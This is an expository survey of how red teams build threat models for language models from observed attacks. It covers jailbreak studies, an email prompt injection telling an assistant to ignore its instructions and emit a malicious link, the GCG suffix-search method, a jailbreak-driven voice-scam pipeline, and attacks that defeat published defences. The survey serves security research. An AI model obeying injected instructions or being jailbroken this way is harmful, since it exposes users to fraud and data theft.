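# Building red-team threat models for language models from observed attacks, and keeping them current

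## What a threat model is and where evidence about attackers comes from

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its failures before others do. It began in military war-gaming, where a team played the enemy to expose the holes in a plan. Computer security later adopted the practice, and the companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now treat it as a standard safety check. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* and observe that AI red teams usually picture a threat as a hostile person trying to break the system, an assumption they inherited along with the method.

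A red team doesn't have time to imitate every possible attacker, so it has to choose. A threat model records that choice by stating who may attack a system, what access and methods they may use, which weakness they may exploit, and what harm could result. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, classes threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side.

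The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses the example of a bank vault to explain why the choice of threat model matters. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about someone persuading a clerk to open the vault gives its team the personnel files. The second team should leave the lockpicks behind, since a clerk might notice them. If the bank equips its testers to imitate the wrong thief, the vault stays shut during the test and the bank is reassured without good reason.

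Papers on machine-learning security often use the term more narrowly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misread them), defines a threat model as the set of conditions under which a defender claims security. According to the paper, a convincing threat model assumes at least that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it. This assumption makes sense for judging a defence, which should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but it is a worse guide to which attackers a red team should imitate. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the threat models behind the six most studied attacks with practice by surveying 271 industry practitioners.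 All of the threat models applied to real uses of AI, but researchers had often assumed that the attacker had information that outsiders seldom have.

An attacker may be a misuser, who uses a language model as a tool to harm third parties, or a system attacker, who targets a deployed AI system, its operator or its users. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI Red Team, describes a scammer in each role. The misuser uses a language model to talk to the victim of a fraud. The system attacker never uses the model directly, but emails someone whose AI assistant summarises incoming mail. Hidden text in the email instructs the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. This is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content that a model reads and then follows.

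A misuser on a commercial service has an account and a history of prompts, and the victim is somewhere else, whereas in the email case the account holder is the victim. A refusal would stop the misuser, but the email assistant has to read the attacker's text to do its job, and must do so without obeying it.

Some threat models fit neither description. Microsoft's team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. CSET's example is a chatbot that gives a layperson false legal advice, which the person then relies on in court. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, mention a case in which the software itself is the adversary, and compare it to an insider threat.

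### Microsoft's template

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The team developed a five-part template from that work. The table lists each part with the team's entries for the scam case.

| Part | What the red team writes down | Entry for the scam case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test, from end to end | A state-of-the-art language model |
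| Actor | The person whom the team imitates | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method used at each stage, and the steps that someone would need to repeat it | Tactic: access to the model, through its programming interface. Tactic: evasion of defences, through a jailbreak. Procedure: (1) send a jailbreaking prompt that explains the aim of the scam and some persuasion techniques; (2) connect the model's output to a text-to-speech system; (3) connect its input to a speech-to-text system |
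| Weakness | The vulnerability that makes the attack possible | Insufficient safety training |
| Impact | The harm downstream | A person falls for the scam and may lose money or have their identity stolen |

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Here it was a prompt assuring the model that nobody would be harmed. Two speech systems then allowed the text generator to hold spoken calls: one let the operators control the tone of voice, and the other let a person talk back naturally. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept. They do not report how often people were fooled, so the entry under impact is a reasonable projection from the system's parts.

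Although impact comes last in the template, the team recommends starting there, by asking what harm could follow from what the system can do and where people will use it, then working backwards to the routes an attacker could take. A model that summarises patient records needs different tests from the same model helping with short stories. A model's capabilities also rule out some attacks. Larger models can often read base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, so a malicious instruction encoded that way may get through to them. A small model that cannot decode the string is immune to this attack, and testing it that way would probably waste time.

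Where possible, the team takes its labels for tactics and techniques from two catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The older one, ATT&CK, covers intrusions into computer systems generally, and MITRE (2026) describes it as grounded in real-world observations. *MITRE ATT&CK*, by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, explains its design. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as dumping passwords from the operating system, and a sub-technique is a more specific version, such as dumping them from a particular area of Windows memory. A procedure is what a specific attacker did, such as the hacking group APT28 using the scripting tool PowerShell to access that memory. In October 2025, the main part of the catalogue, which covers company networks, had 14 tactics, 216 techniques and 475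 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (*Updates*, 2026), so anyone comparing attack counts by tactic across years needs to know which version of the catalogue each count uses.

ATT&CK sorts actions by purpose, and an attack chain puts them in order, from reconnaissance to the final objective. The best-known attack chain model is the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin. MITRE considers such models useful for seeing an attacker's overall process but too coarse to convey the individual actions. One of Microsoft's operations followed a chain against an application that contained a language model. The testers first used prompt injections in a low-resource language (one with little training text) to find out which internal functions the application had. They then used an indirect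 injection to make it write a script that called those functions, and finally ran the script to extract private user data. Chains also help distinguish between kinds of misuse that are all called "AI-assisted" attacks. A chatbot that polishes a criminal's phishing email helps with one stage. Help with the whole sequence requires an agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps) and scaffolding (the code and tools around the model that let it carry out those steps by itself).

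### Imagined, shown and seen in use

None of the five parts of Microsoft's template has a place to record how the red team knows about the actor. A team could fill in the whole template, with correct ATT&CK labels, for an attacker who does not exist. A threat model therefore also needs a grade of evidence for each attack in it, and three grades are enough to begin with.

An attack is *imagined* if somebody has described how it would go and nobody is known to have done it. It is *shown* if researchers or testers have made it work. It is *seen in use* if there is evidence that a real attacker carried it out against a target who had not agreed to the test. (ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has carried a similar label for its techniques since September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for that catalogue.)

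The evidence for an attack can grow stronger over time. Bullwinkel and colleagues introduce the poisoned email as a hypothetical example to illustrate their template. A few pages later, they describe the operation that used an indirect injection to help steal private data, so the evidence for this general method had already reached *shown*. It moves to *seen in use* when a defender first finds such an email, written by a criminal, in a real inbox. AI-assisted intrusion has already reached *seen in use*. Sinha and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that real attackers were turning to AI for parts of the attack chain, and the October 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the new campaigns in ATT&CK.

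Researchers may even speed up attackers' adoption of new techniques by publishing them. MITRE includes published offensive research in ATT&CK partly because attackers have a record of adopting it. A red team should perhaps treat a newly demonstrated attack as a forecast of real attacks, and one that publication makes slightly more likely to come true.

Other attacks get stuck. Some of the most studied methods in machine-learning security use gradients, calculations of how each small change in an input would shift the model's output, which normally require access to the model's insides. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) deals with software that spots intrusions in network traffic, and repeats a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues: there is no concrete evidence that any real attacker has ever used gradients to slip past such software. Outsiders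 cannot see the gradients of a deployed detector, and blind, simple alterations are easier to generate anyway. (Whether computed attacks on language models deserve the same verdict is a matter of dispute.)

Attackers may be using a technique even when there is no public evidence of it. MITRE sorts its own evidence of use into four categories. Behaviour is *reported* when there are public accounts of attackers doing it, and *reported, non-public* when the technique is publicly known but the accounts of its use are private. *Underreported* behaviour is probably happening, but there is at most circumstantial evidence because the people who know about it cannot or will not say so. *Unreported* behaviour is behaviour that no source claims attackers have used, and new research by red teams may fall into this category. The last three can look the same to an outsider, so an attack that a red team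 has filed under *shown* may be one that no criminal wants to use, or one that a company knows about but won't discuss for legal reasons.

How broadly one describes the attack also matters. Evidence that someone has used a jailbreak for fraud shows that the technique is real, but not that anyone has built the three-step voice system in the table. A threat model that gives the specific procedure the same grade as the general technique overstates the evidence. MITRE similarly warns its analysts not to record a technique as used unless a report states that it was or the incident could not have happened any other way.

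### Who gets to see attackers

Threat intelligence is evidence about actual attackers and their methods that has been collected and analysed. For language models, the raw observations come from five main sources.

- Provider logs are the records that a company keeps of the accounts, prompts and answers on its models. They offer the closest view of a misuser at work, but the company loses sight of what happens after the misuser copies an answer elsewhere, and it never sees people who run an openly available model on their own machines.
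- Incident reports come from victims, security firms and investigators. Attacks that nobody noticed are missing from them, and so are most of those that somebody did notice, since by MITRE's account the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public.
- On public forums people trade jailbreaks and boast about them. A researcher can collect methods there in bulk without learning which ones anybody used to do harm, or what circulates in private groups.
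- Bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report a flaw) and competitions put skilled people to work on a target that the organiser picked, under the organiser's rules, and so the organiser cannot observe what a criminal would have chosen to go after.
- Decoy systems, or honeypots, are machines that defenders put online in the hope that someone will attack them. They miss the attacker who selects a victim with care, or who recognises the trap.

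Bounties and competitions don't fit neatly into the three grades. The attackers are real people with something to gain, but they have permission, so their successful attacks belong under *shown*.

All these gaps are selection effects, which arise because some attackers are more likely to be seen than others. Combining sources helps less than one might hope. A provider's logs record many misusers, while decoys catch only system attackers, because someone who wants a chatbot's help with a fraud has no reason to break into a stranger's server. A red team cannot work out from either source how common one kind of attacker is relative to the other. MITRE has met the same problem in ordinary computer security, where the public record holds fewer incidents of sustained, targeted attack on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows. Attackers may prefer Windows, or fewer people may be watching the other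 systems, and the count alone cannot show which. MITRE responded by also accepting other evidence of real-world use where it fitted the way such attackers typically behave.

### Yesterday's systems and attackers who may never come

Even complete evidence from all five sources would only cover attacks on earlier systems. Nobody could hijack an email assistant before email assistants existed, and each new capability or tool that a developer gives a model may open a route that no past attacker had the chance to use. A red team can try to fill this gap by imagining future attackers, but they may never appear, and preparing for them takes time away from studying the ordinary methods that criminals are using now.

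It is unclear how fast the record goes stale. In an abstract for MITRE's ATT&CK conference, *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary calls the ever-changing threat landscape a cliché. He says attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years, while the names of the threats changed. The abstract is short, reflects one firm's view of its own customers, and concerns conventional intrusions, but it is a useful corrective. MITRE also expects tactics to stay fairly stable because attackers' goals seldom change, although it added a tactic called "Impact" in 2019, after ransomware and disk-wiping attacks showed that some intruders wanted to cause damage as well as steal. Records of attackers' goals probably go out of date slowly, and records of particular methods against particular AI products quickly, but this is an inference rather than a measured result.

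Security specialists also disagree about how closely a red team should follow the record of observed attacks. NIST's *red team* entry refers to emulating a "potential" adversary, which could cover many kinds of attacker. MITRE's design paper defines adversary emulation as imitating specific attackers on the basis of threat intelligence, and red-teaming as adopting an adversarial mindset *without* known threat intelligence. Sinha and colleagues, however, call emulating adversaries the defining feature of red-teaming, and complain that AI red teams rarely do it. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about its older counterpart in computer security. None of the AI papers reported scanning the target or analysing its vulnerabilities, and none of the security papers reported attacking an AI component. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance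 and Security* (2026) relays a similar complaint from a literature comparison, that most work on generative AI concentrates on jailbreak prompts with little threat modelling. Published papers are weak evidence of what company red teams do in private, though, and Microsoft's template is one sign that some of them are more systematic than the literature suggests.

Sinha and colleagues recommend profiling each likely attacker, using threat intelligence and the system's own operating records, and updating the profiles frequently. They also allow a team to use a speculative threat model to look for emerging techniques, so long as the model is comprehensive and grounded in reality and the team sticks to it during the test. Grounding a model in reality is hard for a new kind of product, because there may be no attackers yet to learn from. Microsoft's scam study started from a capability instead.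 The team suspected that newer models might be unusually persuasive and asked what a criminal could do with that. They found that the pieces of a scam could be combined, but could only guess whether any scammer would go to the trouble.

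## Jailbreaks people write and jailbreaks computed by algorithms

Outsiders can study jailbreaks more easily than most attacks on language models, because the people who write them often post them publicly. Researchers have interviewed these people, collected their prompts and searched chat logs for more. Other researchers have written programs that compute jailbreaks, which can look nothing like what a person would type, so a red team has to decide which kind to imitate.

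### The people who write jailbreaks

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one for more names. The interviewees included research scientists, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers tagged almost 27 hours of recordings and built their account of the activity from the tags, a method from sociology called grounded theory.

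Most of the interviewees broke models for fun. Others were curious, worried about the technology, paid to do it, or pleased by the attention. As far as the interviewers could tell, none of them wanted to commit a crime. They worked by hand and mostly spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Inie and colleagues sorted their attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, including role-play, fictional settings, persuasion and encoded text. One professional red teamer recalled starting with an algorithmic framework from academic research, then starting over with the methods Twitter users had been using for six months.

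The interviewees also saw developers block approaches from week to week, and the researchers observed that specific techniques went out of date sooner than broad strategies. This modestly supports keeping a record of strategies even after the prompts in it stop working.

The sample only includes people who published their jailbreaks and agreed to talk about them. A fraudster has good reasons to do neither.

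In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the prompts themselves, gathering 15,140 that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly by the labels that users had given them. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. The title comes from DAN, short for "do anything now", a character without rules that some jailbreaks tell ChatGPT to play.

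Most of the accounts that shared jailbreaks belonged to amateurs, and 79% of the 803 accounts did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most prolific of them shared 36 over 250 days, and quickly moved from attacking GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4.

People also changed where they shared jailbreaks. Until August 2023 most appeared on Discord and Reddit, but from September websites supplied more than 75% of them. Two of the 11 largest families of similar prompts appeared on only one website, so a red team that watched only Reddit would have missed them. Another family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

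Shen and colleagues then tested 55 of the jailbreaks on six models, with 390 questions covering 13 kinds of forbidden use. On GPT-3.5 the average success rate was 69%, and five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, the researchers had GPT-4 write the questions, so the test combined methods that people really used with aims that a model made up. Some of the aims were fairly mild. For political lobbying, one of the 13 categories, models often answered the question without a jailbreak, and adding one sometimes made them less likely to answer.

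Public posts don't include jailbreaks that people use but never share. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for these in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two datasets of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers took conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these by hand, identified 35 tactics, and had GPT-4 look for these and any new ones in the rest. "Tactic" here means a single trick of wording, which is closer to what ATT&CK calls a technique. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances, an average of about six per prompt, which fell into 5,688 distinct clusters.

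A set of 666 DAN-style prompts from public sites yielded only 510 clusters. Some of the difference comes from sample size, as the log sample was 25 times larger, and the DAN-style prompts contained slightly more tactics each. Still, the logs contained tricks that earlier lists had missed, such as putting a content warning before the harmful request. These jailbreaks count as *seen in use* under the grades introduced earlier because people had tried them on working chatbots, though the logs don't show whether anyone used the answers to do harm.

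Jailbreaking doesn't take much expertise. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a study in which 92 people from varied backgrounds tried to write jailbreaks. It found that participants without specific training could do so, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often.

These prompts and models date from 2022 to 2024, and comparable counts of jailbreaks from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The closest recent measurement is of prompt injections in web pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tracked these attacks on a working system between September 2025 and September 2026. It had recorded 481 combinations of attack type, placement and goal by the end of 2025, and added 42, 72 and 19 more in the first three quarters of 2026. If jailbreaks develop similarly, a collection that ends in 2023 is missing many newer attacks, but the two kinds of attack have different authors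 and may develop at different speeds.

### How an algorithm computes a jailbreak

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used these probabilities to turn jailbreaking into a search problem. Its method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of extra tokens, often gibberish. The program repeatedly changes the suffix to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request.

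Write $x_{1:n}$ for the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to open its reply in this way.

The objective covers only the opening of the response because a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to answer. If the attacker targeted a full scripted answer, the suffix would work for only one request, and the objective would exclude other answers that served just as well. Targeting the word "Sure" alone would be too loose, because a suffix that makes the model forget the request and tell a joke could also produce a "Sure".

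The search repeats three steps.

1. For each position in the suffix, the program calculates the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much each possible replacement token would lower it. It keeps the $k$ most promising tokens for that position.
2. It picks $B$ of these replacements at random, each of which changes a single token, and runs the model on every one to find the true loss.
3. It keeps the replacement with the lowest loss and starts again.

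The second step is needed because the gradient only approximates the effect of swapping whole tokens. This step also accounts for most of the computation. For example, a search of 500 rounds with 500 candidates each would run the model 250,000 times.

The first step requires access to the model's internal parameters, which a ChatGPT customer doesn't have. Zou and colleagues therefore computed suffixes on smaller, openly available models and pasted them into the commercial ones. To make a suffix transfer, they added up the losses over many harmful requests and several models, so that a single string had to work for all of them. The method produced 99 out of 100 harmful behaviours on Vicuna, one of the open models. The transferred suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% against Claude. The researchers suspect the attack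 transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output.

GCG has succeeded much less often on other open models. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran it with 520 harmful requests on two of Meta's older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One researcher read the answers and judged that it succeeded 4.2% and 5.0% of the time. They also tested a method that disables refusals by altering the model's internals, and its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the model and how they scored the answers.

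GCG therefore looks like an odd choice for most attackers. An attacker who has a copy of the model has a much stronger option, and the search can't be run on the target without one. GCG's main use to a real attacker would be to compute a suffix on another model and transfer it to the target.

### The case that researchers study the wrong attacker

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that research on attacking machine learning had drifted away from what attackers do. The idea grew out of a July 2022 research seminar, which they recall opened with Kathrin Grosse presenting an extensive survey of practitioners about machine learning security. They cite abundant real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics, draw on three case studies, and ask researchers to build threat models around what an attack costs. The title sums up the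 earlier point about gradients and intrusion detectors.

*How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, brought a similar complaint to language models. Put together, the two make roughly this argument:

1. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works.
2. Against a chatbot, it is cheaper to write or copy a prompt than to compute one.
3. Most real attackers therefore write or copy their prompts, and many of them wear the model down over several turns of conversation.
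4. Researchers nevertheless give a disproportionate share of their attention to computed prompts.
5. A red team that takes its attackers from the research literature will prepare for people it is unlikely to meet and neglect the ones it will.

The evidence that attackers prefer methods that take little effort mostly predates chatbots. Apruzzese and colleagues posted their paper a month after ChatGPT's release, so their cases are weak evidence about people who jailbreak language models. But the same reasoning probably applies to language models, and in one respect more strongly. The classic attacks on image classifiers require tiny changes to many pixels, which a person can't work out by hand, whereas anyone can type a sentence. The afternoon's work that Inie's interviewees described fits this well.

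There is less evidence about long conversations. The talk says that people who attack over several turns are very common and that research has mostly ignored them. But *WildTeaming at Scale* took its prompts only from single-turn conversations, and Shen and colleagues collected prompts that people had posted for others to copy. The two main studies of real users therefore can't show how common multi-turn attacks are.

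The complaint about gradients may also be growing weaker. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compares 34 attack methods. Only six require full access to the target model, and three more need a substitute model for developing the attack. Only five of the 34 work over several turns, so the talk's point about conversations still seems fair.

A weakness in the argument is that attackers can use computed suffixes without computing gradients themselves. If a researcher publishes a suffix that works on many models, anyone can paste it into a chatbot, just as thousands of people pasted DAN, without repeating a search that took 250,000 runs of a model. Computed suffixes would therefore appeal to ordinary misusers for as long as the suffixes worked, though developers can be expected to block the published ones.

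The talk also criticizes how researchers count successful jailbreaks. Newer models refuse less often by design, but many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) still count any answer as a safety failure, even when the developer's own policy would allow it. Wan and colleagues found that different scoring methods can give different results for the same answers. One automated scorer rated Llama 2 more vulnerable to GCG than Llama 3, a second found the reverse, and human review showed hardly any difference.

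Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a threat model for jailbreaking as a triple $(s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$, where $s$ is the criterion for success, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of harmful requests that attackers want answered, and $\mathcal{C}$ covers the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. They hold that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. By this standard, the 95% that Shen and colleagues measured for the best hand-written jailbreaks and GCG's 84% don't show which kind of attack is more effective, because the requests and conditions differed.

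Studies of real jailbreakers give a red team good evidence about methods, which belong under $\mathcal{C}$ in the triple, but very little about $\mathcal{D}$, what people want from a jailbroken model. A red team needs records of misuse to learn that.

### Limits on odd text and computing power

*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* proposes keeping computed attacks but limiting them to what a realistic attacker could manage. It limits how unnatural an attack's text can be and how much computation the attack can use.

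The measure of unnaturalness is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 9 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among nine equally likely ones. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for gibberish. The probabilities can come from any language model, but the proposal uses an N-gram model, which predicts each token from the few before it, based on how often such sequences occur in a trillion tokens of text. This makes the measure independent of any one company's model and lets a person see which sequences made a prompt look strange. The measure of computation is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps, that a computer performs during the attack.

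The perplexity limit hits GCG hard. The researchers behind *WildTeaming at Scale* compared four methods on Vicuna, using Vicuna itself to calculate perplexity.

| Method | How it produces a jailbreak | Success rate | Average attempts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | A language model combines tactics found in users' prompts | 93.1% | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| PAIR | A language model proposes a prompt and revises it after seeing the target's reply | 94.3% | 3.6 | 9.4 |
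| AutoDAN | A search program varies jailbreaks that people wrote | 89.3% | Not given | 13.7 |
| GCG | A search program uses gradients to choose a suffix | 89.9% | Not given | 4,062.6 |

After existing attacks were adapted to fit both limits, even the best struggled to succeed more than 40% of the time against safety-trained models. The paper concludes that chat models are less prone to such attacks in realistic conditions than people had believed. This is reasonable as a relative claim, but a 40% success rate is not reassuring when a misuser loses little by failing and trying again.

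The limits also describe real attackers imperfectly. Some of Inie's interviewees sent models encoded text or tables of numbers, which an N-gram model would score as very unnatural even though a person chose to send them. A strict perplexity limit would exclude these attacks. Such a limit makes most sense when the defender actually blocks strange-looking text.

The computing limit has the opposite problem, because it doesn't count human effort. Someone can spend an afternoon rewording a prompt, or copy a suffix from a website, and use almost no FLOPs. A threat model based on cost, as Apruzzese and colleagues wanted, would have to include the attacker's time and account for attackers sharing jailbreaks.

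### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The strongest reason to keep studying worst-case attackers is that a defence can do well against every known prompt and still fail when somebody tries to get around it. Defences for image classifiers have failed this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* got past seven of the nine that one leading conference had accepted in 2018.

Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They attacked 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, tailoring their attacks to each defence and using people as well as programs. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

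These attackers had knowledge and patience that a casual misuser lacks, so the 90% is a poor guide to what a developer should expect in ordinary use. But it does undermine the original near-zero figures as evidence that the defences were strong.

Adapting a jailbreak doesn't always take much skill, either. When Shen and colleagues tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks had fallen below a 10% success rate. Replaying only old jailbreaks would have made the model look safer than it was, because slight rewording made the most effective ones work more often. Their success rate rose from 48% to 78% when the researchers changed 5% of the words, and to 86% when they changed 10%.

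The 28 persistent accounts in the collection had been refining their prompts for months, so realistic threat models, as well as worst-case ones, should include attackers who adapt. A red team could start with prompts that people have used and let its testers rework them for about as long as those accounts did. The testers would still be imitating an observed attacker, including the way that attacker responds to the defence. Testing the defence against a determined expert would remain a separate exercise with a much larger budget.

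### Language models that write jailbreaks

Computed jailbreaks differed most from human ones in 2023, when they were usually gibberish and finding one usually took gradients and a great many runs of a model. PAIR, the second method in the table, produces readable text without gradients and in far fewer runs. One language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's refusal and tries again, much as a person would. Against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 79% of requests and took about 10 attempts on average. WildTeaming did about as well with an average of 9. Neither method needs access to the target's internals, and WildTeaming can use Mixtral, an openly available model, to write its attacks.

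People outside laboratories also ask chatbots to suggest ways of attacking them. Some of those Inie and colleagues interviewed in the winter of 2022–23 were already doing so.

By 2024, a person with an account and a second model could search for a jailbreak with fairly modest resources, at least against the models of the time. The GPT-4 figures come from an automated scorer, and that model is now more than three years old. Current models may take far more attempts. Xu and colleagues, however, list the cost of running a second model among the obstacles to large-scale testing, along with the computing needs of methods like GCG. They also regard attacks through the ordinary chat interface as a broad threat with a low barrier to entry.

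It is less clear that ordinary attackers have any reason to use automated search. Copying a working prompt from a website takes even less effort, and by the reasoning of Apruzzese and colleagues, most misusers will do that for as long as it works. Automated search becomes worthwhile when developers block public prompts faster than people can rewrite them, so better defences may push attackers towards it.

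For now, a red team should probably grade automated jailbreak-writing as *shown*. A provider could find evidence for a higher grade in its own logs, such as an account that sends dozens of fluent variations on one forbidden request within a few minutes, each revised in response to the previous refusal.

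## Google: from records of misuse to tests of attack stages

A company's records of misuse show what attackers ask a model for, which public jailbreak collections seldom show. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used such records to work out which parts of a cyberattack Google DeepMind should test its models on.

They started from a complaint about existing tests, which is that a high score on a hacking puzzle doesn't tell a company which of its defences to strengthen. In their view, the main danger from advanced AI was that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. Discovering an unknown flaw in a program can take an expert months, for example, and costs like this have largely kept complex attacks to well-funded groups. They therefore set out to measure cost, in four stages:

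1. Collect a set of typical attacks from real incidents.
2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning the steps in each attack that cost the attacker most.
3. Design tests of whether a model makes those steps cheaper.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for the change in cost.

### A basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They also used a public database of major attacks, along with incident records from Mandiant, Google's breach-investigation business. One of their sources covered how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, Google's family of models.

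Many of the requests count as misuse mainly because of who sent them. One was about routing rules in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Under the grades introduced earlier, these requests are good evidence that real attackers ask for this kind of help, but weak evidence that they used the answers in an attack.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. A statistics office can't follow every price, so it fills a basket with typical purchases and tracks what the basket costs. They filled theirs with typical attacks and planned to keep changing the contents as attackers changed their habits. An attack earned its place by three criteria:

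- prevalence, or how often it appears in real incidents;
- severity, including financial loss, disruption and the sensitivity of any stolen data;
- likely benefit from AI, judged from records of misuse and from tests of what models can do.

They ended up with seven attack chains. Phishing and malware are the most familiar. Denial-of-service attacks flood a service with traffic, and man-in-the-middle attacks intercept communications. SQL injection passes commands to a database through a website's input fields, and cross-site scripting plants malicious scripts in web pages. Zero-day attacks exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

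Phishing met all three criteria. It is one of the most common ways attackers get into an organisation, it led to the leak of the Democratic National Committee's emails in 2016, and Google had already seen attackers ask for more persuasive fraudulent emails.

The third criterion makes sense for a test of AI, but it makes the basket an unrepresentative sample of cybercrime. The basket excludes any common attack that AI doesn't help with, so it probably overstates how much AI lowers attackers' costs overall. The tests also concentrate on areas where the researchers already expected AI to matter, which makes unexpected effects elsewhere harder to find. The chains overlap, too. The phishing examples include a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot, although ransomware belongs to the malware chain.

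### Which stages cost the most

Each chain runs through the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain. Rodriguez and colleagues first went through Mandiant's reconstructions of past attacks to find the bottlenecks. They identified three for phishing: learning about the target, creating the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it. They expected AI to help by gathering public information, writing convincing emails and tailoring them to each person.

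Rodriguez and colleagues then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the costs of 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money a median-skilled Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. A second expert checked each case or estimated it independently. The team converted the working time into dollars at a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

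| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization: preparing the malicious code | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery: getting it to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation: using a flaw to break in | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation: securing a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
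| Command and control: directing the malware remotely | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives: stealing or destroying | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Weaponization stands out, costing roughly five months of one expert's salary. The figure for the last stage is much less reliable because a single attack, SolarWinds, accounts for most of it. Without SolarWinds, that stage's average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500 and its share falls to 11%.

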